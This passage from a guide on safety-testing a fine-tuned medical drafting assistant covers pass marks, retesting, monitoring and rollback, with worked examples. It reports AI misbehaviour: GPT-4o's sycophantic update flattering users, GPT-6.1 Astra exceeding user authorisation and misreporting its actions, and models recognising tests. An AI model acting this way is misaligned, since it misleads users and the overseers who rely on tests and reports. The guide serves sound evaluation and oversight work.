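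According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the regulator helped to design the tests, but the companies ran all of them and analysed the results. Tortus deserves credit for reporting unflattering figures, but another company might have stopped at the virtual tests. The programme did not study fine-tuning. Its results support testing products in realistic conditions, but they don't show that a list of questions sent by email would have uncovered the same faults.

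Testing firms have their own interests too. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, about a test of a Singapore Airlines assistant, argues that outside testing can reveal problems that internal testing misses. This is plausible, but Resaro sells outside testing. Before hiring a firm, a team should ask who will choose the requests, whether people with relevant expertise will read the answers, and whether the firm will test with the filters off. The service should also receive the report directly, because a supplier that commissions the test might pass on only the favorable parts.

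An official list of suppliers doesn't replace a test. NHS England, for example, keeps a registry of companies that offer note-taking products similar to the one Tortus makes. The companies certify themselves. NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete, and says it doesn't endorse any of them.

### Example: the health service's exchange with its supplier

Suppose the health service sends its supplier all ten requests. Within two days, the supplier replies that the assistant is "built on a leading safety-trained model" that refused 98% of harmful requests in its developer's published tests. It attaches a completed questionnaire and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It also says that it monitors quality continuously and that only authorised staff have access to the model.

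The team learns from this reply that the developer's original model did well in the developer's own test. The supplier could have sent the same reply even if the assistant no longer refused anything. The supplier doesn't mention the training on patients' messages or the compression, and the certificate covers its procedures, not how the assistant behaves.

The senior nurse writes back and asks for one thing first. She wants the supplier to send the same requests to the developer's official release and to the file installed on the service's server, with the filters off and then on. She also asks for the fingerprint of the file it tests. Three weeks later, an engineer sends these results:

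| Test | Official starting model, no filters | Installed model, filters off | Installed model, filters on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to 500 harmful requests | 10 (2.0%) | 45 (9.0%) | 12 (2.4%) |
| Refused or blocked, out of 200 harmless but sensitive questions | 14 (7.0%) | 9 (4.5%) | 31 (15.5%) |

The middle column shows that the installed model's own guardrails are much weaker than the official model's. The engineer writes in the covering note that, with its filters on, the assistant is "in line with the starting model", and the two rates, 2.4% and 2.0%, are close. However, this depends on the filters, which stop 33 of the installed model's 45 unsafe answers and which the supplier can switch off remotely. The filtered assistant also fails to answer more than twice as many harmless questions as the starting model, so some worried patients would wait longer for a reply.

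The fingerprint matches the one the service's IT staff calculated, so these results describe the installed file. They don't show whether the training, the compression or a doubtful original download made the file less safe.

The team marks what it has learned against its original list:

| Request | After the first reply | After the before-and-after table |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage record | Nothing new | The tested and installed files match, but the source of the original download is still unknown |
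| Training data | Nothing new | Nothing new: the supplier hasn't counted how many questions the starting model refused |
| Before-and-after results | Starting model only | The unsafe response rate is 2% for the official model and 9% for the installed one |
| Subjects, languages and conversations | No evidence | No evidence, because the supplier gave only totals |
| Over-refusal | No evidence | The model refuses slightly less, but the filters block many harmless questions |
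| Human checks of the judge | No evidence | The supplier named the judge, but nobody checked its labels |
| Training runs | No evidence | One run, tested once |
| Filters off | No evidence | The filters hide most of the loss |
| Who can alter the weights | "Authorised staff" | No names or roles yet |
| Retesting policy | "Continuous monitoring" | No list of changes that would lead to a new test |

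While the supplier works on the gaps, two nurses write 50 messages like those patients send, and the service compares the models' drafts. In four cases only the installed model fails to tell the patient to get urgent help, and in one case only the starting model does.

The difference between four and one could easily be chance, and the installed model's true failure rate on such messages could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. However, one of the four drafts reassures a patient who has taken twice the maximum dose of paracetamol, which is dangerous whatever the true rate is. The team sends all four drafts to the engineer. It also asks for the 45 unsafe answers, with any hazardous details removed, and a random sample of the answers the judge labelled safe, so that the service's clinicians can check them.

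## Approving, refusing and retesting a fine-tuned model

To decide whether staff may use the model, the team needs a pass mark, meaning the test results it will accept as good enough. None of the main EU or US rules sets one for an ordinary fine-tuned model, so the team has to choose its own.

### Three kinds of pass mark

The first kind allows the fine-tuned model to be worse than the starting model by no more than a set margin. This isolates what the supplier's changes did, and some of the judge model's mistakes cancel out. The measured increase alone isn't enough, because chance could have made it look small. The upper end of its 95% interval should also be below the margin m:

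(b − c)/n + 1.96 × √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n < m

Here n is the number of requests, b is the number whose answers became unsafe, and c is the number whose answers became safe. Suppose a supplier tests 100 requests, and 5 become unsafe while 1 becomes safe. McNemar's statistic is only 1.6, so the supplier can honestly report "no significant difference". But the upper end of the interval is 8.7 percentage points, so the test is too small to rule out a real increase in unsafe answers.

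A margin is a poor safeguard if the starting model was unsafe. A medical version of the general Qwen model in Li's test, for example, could match it and still be unfit for patients. A margin can also let damage build up. If each update may be 3 points worse than the version before it, five updates could make the model 15 points worse, so the team should always compare each update with the original starting model.

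An absolute ceiling on the unsafe response rate avoids both problems. It also works when the starting model is no longer available, and a board can understand it easily. However, the measured rate depends heavily on the requests and the judge, so a 5% ceiling could be strict on one test and meaningless on another. It would also allow a model's unsafe response rate to rise eightfold, from 0.5% to 4%.

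The third kind of pass mark permits no failures on a short list of the gravest cases, so an average can't hide one terrible answer. The list is short enough for clinicians to read every answer themselves instead of relying on a judge model. But a short list can't prove that failures are rare. A model that fails on 5% of such messages would pass a list of 20 about 36% of the time. Sending each message several times makes the test stricter, but with enough repeats even a very good model will probably fail. A model that fails once in 100 answers on average has only a 37% chance of producing 100 good ones in a row. The team also has to replace cases once the supplier has seen them.

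A sensible team would use all three, plus a limit on over-refusal.

### Setting the marks before the results arrive

In the health service's test, the assistant gave 12 unsafe answers to 500 requests with its filters on. The 95% interval runs from 1.4% to 4.1%, so the product passes a 5% ceiling and narrowly fails a 4% one. Both ceilings sound reasonable, but somebody who chose between them after seeing the result would be choosing whether to approve the product, perhaps with a signed contract and a launch date in mind.

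Before the supplier runs any tests, the team should therefore write down the marks, the test conditions and the name of the person who decides. It should also settle what happens if a result is inconclusive. For a product that advises patients, the default should be more testing, not approval.

Suppose the health service's team did this before the senior nurse asked for the comparison, and also marked 20 of the nurses' 50 messages as the most serious cases, including the one about paracetamol.

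| Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Filters off: the whole interval for the increase is below 3 points | 7 points worse (4.4 to 9.6) | Fail |
| Filters on: the whole interval for the unsafe response rate is below 5% | 2.4% (1.4% to 4.1%) | Pass |
| No failures on the 20 gravest messages | At least one, the reassuring draft about paracetamol | Fail |
| Filters on: no more than 10% of harmless but sensitive questions refused or blocked | 15.5% | Fail |

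The team returns the model for repair. Approving it on condition that a person reviews every draft would add no protection, because staff already read every draft. Even if staff caught 90% of the roughly 4.5 unsafe drafts that the installed model would write each month without its filters, about five a year would still reach patients.

The supplier has to start again from the developer's official release, since nobody knows where the first copy came from. The supplier can then repeat the training with safety examples mixed in and send the exact compressed file for testing. Meanwhile, staff write the replies themselves.

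### What would change the decision

The clinicians haven't yet checked the judge's labels. They might find that 30 of the 45 answers labelled unsafe were harmless, all on requests the starting model had answered safely, and that the other labels were right. In that case, only 10 answers would have become unsafe and 5 would have become safe. The increase would be 1 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, and the model would pass the first mark. The team would still refuse it because of the paracetamol draft and the blocked questions, but the supplier would have much less to fix.

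A successful repair would change the decision too. Suppose the new version gives 14 unsafe answers with the filters off, with 8 requests becoming unsafe and 4 becoming safe. The increase is 0.8 points and the upper end of its interval is 2.2, below the margin. If the new version also passes the other marks, the team can approve it on these conditions:

- a member of staff reads every draft before sending it
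- messages that mention an overdose or suicidal thoughts go straight to staff, without a draft
- the approval expires after six months unless the team renews it

The team should measure how well the first condition works. In a training exercise, it could mix 30 faulty drafts with 270 good ones and count how many of the faulty ones the readers catch. If they catch 27, their true catch rate is probably somewhere between 74% and 97%. Staff who know they are in an exercise may also read more carefully than usual. If the readers catch only half, the team should stop treating review as a strong safeguard and reconsider the approval.

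The decision also depends on how the model will be used. The team might reasonably have accepted a wider margin for a tool that drafted newsletters. If the assistant sent its replies without anyone reading them, even the repaired version would be hard to approve on this evidence.

### When the tests look good and the testers are uneasy

A model can pass every test and still have a serious fault that nobody thought to measure. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI trained GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, further. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

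According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the good results and launched the update because the users in the trial liked it. It withdrew the update within days and later described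 the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

OpenAI then committed to treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement. It began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned an optional early trial for some launches. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

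The company wrote this account of its own mistake after everyone knew who had been right. Testers have probably felt uneasy about plenty of updates that turned out fine, so a team that let any vague worry block a release would approve very little. A workable rule is to follow up unease with a specific check, which takes an afternoon. The worried tester picks a few examples, a colleague writes 20 similar messages, and staff compare both models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

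The health service could easily repeat OpenAI's mistake. Patients may well give high ratings to a courteous draft that tells them not to worry. The service could then mistake those ratings, or a large share of drafts that staff send unchanged, for success.

### Two decisions from 2026

OpenAI made the opposite choice in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Pearl (2026) adds in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was reportedly less inclined to "laziness". OpenAI did not let this improvement make up for the decline. In 2025, it had promised to treat deception,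 among other behaviours, as a reason to block a launch.

The case concerns a new model that carries out tasks, not a customer's fine-tuned one, and the faults had little to do with refusing harmful requests. But the comparison with a predecessor works much like a margin.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but objects that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The same concern applies on a smaller scale to a supplier that judges its own repair. It also applies inside the health service, where the manager who chose the product has a reason to want it approved, so the senior nurse should make the final decision.

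OpenAI fixed a fault in its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before releasing it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions, including one with the external biological filters switched off. An early version without those filters rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated model refused every request in the set. Every version refused all the requests when all production safeguards were on, so testing only the complete product would have missed the fault.

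The repair took a week, so returning a model for repair seems less drastic. But a perfect score on the requests that exposed a fault is weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer can fix the model's responses to those requests without fixing its responses to similar ones. The health service should test the repaired model on the original requests, for comparison, and on new ones.

### Which changes call for a retest

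A full test repeats the harmful and harmless requests, the conversations, every language, the runs with filters on and off, and the human checks of the judge. A short test can use the same harmful and harmless requests, since running them takes little effort once the software is ready. It saves time because people read only the answers whose labels changed, plus all the answers to the most serious cases.

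| Change | Test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New training data | Full | Even harmless examples can weaken refusals |
| New starting model | Full, on both models | The old comparison no longer applies |
| New adapter | Full | With a different adapter, it is a different model for safety purposes |
| Compression of an approved model | Short, then full if it gets worse | Rounding changes many weights, usually only slightly |
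| Altered filters or system prompt | Short, on the complete product | The weights are the same, but the product may block or answer different requests |
| New language | Full, in that language | Refusals can weaken in one language and not in another |
| New user group | Short, with new requests, or full if the group is more vulnerable | The model is the same, but the messages and the possible harm are different |

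This division is a judgement about the cost of testing, so a cautious team could give every change a full test. Large developers test updates quite broadly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report on an October update to two existing models, has separate sections on users under 18, mental health, attempts to get around refusals over several messages, and cases that users flagged.

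The team should test several small changes together, after the last adjustment, because each part of the GPT-4o update had looked harmless on its own. When some early reviewers complained about GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI believed they had missed last-minute improvements, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). Testing the wrong version can make a model look better or worse than it is. The file fingerprint shows which version the testers had, but not whether the prompt, the filters or the users have changed.

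If a provider hosts the model, the customer may not notice when it changes. A short test every month, and whenever the provider announces an update, is a reasonable substitute for checking a fingerprint.

### Monitoring after release

Real use will include messages that nobody put in the test. There is also some evidence that models can recognise tests. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in ordinary use. This is probably a smaller concern for an 8-billion-weight drafting assistant, but it is another reason to keep checking.

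Staff already read the health service's drafts, so monitoring can be simple. They record each unsafe draft, and the team investigates when the monthly count reaches a set number. Suppose clinicians reject 2% of drafts as unsafe when the model is working as approved, and 50 high-risk messages a month still receive drafts. If the team investigates at four unsafe drafts, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 1.8% of months, or roughly once in five years. If the rate rose to 9%, the count would reach four in about two months out of three. These figures assume that staff notice every unsafe draft, so in practice a rise would take longer to detect.

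OpenAI needed only two days of early use and feedback to see that its GPT-4o update had gone wrong, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. A health service that receives 50 risky messages a month will notice a problem far more slowly, so it has to rely more on testing before release.

A single serious failure should trigger an investigation, whatever the monthly count. The incident report should include the patient's message, the draft, the reply staff sent, the time, and the versions of the model, prompt and filters. Dangerous drafts that a nurse corrected should also be recorded, because the next reader might miss a similar one. Staff will report more if the form is short and nobody treats a report as an admission of carelessness.

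Each incident can then become a test case. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the ways around refusals that it had found in earlier rounds of testing, which engineers call regression testing. The health service can do the same with its incidents, after removing personal details. The supplier needs to see the original message to fix the problem, so the team should write a few variations and keep them from the supplier for the retest.

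### Returning to the previous version

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt as a quick, partial fix. On Monday it began the full fix, restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A quicker first step for the health service is to switch off the drafts and have staff write the replies. One named person on every shift, including at weekends, should be able to do this without asking the supplier. IT staff can then reinstall the last approved version with its own prompt and filters, check the fingerprint and run a short test. They should rehearse this once before release, since an untested backup may not work. If the team has not approved an earlier version, staff have to keep writing the replies until a repaired version passes.

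Restoring an old version of the model doesn't correct replies that patients have already received. The team should use the incident record to work out when the fault began, then have clinicians reread the replies sent since that date, starting with the high-risk ones. The team should also call any patient who received unsafe advice.
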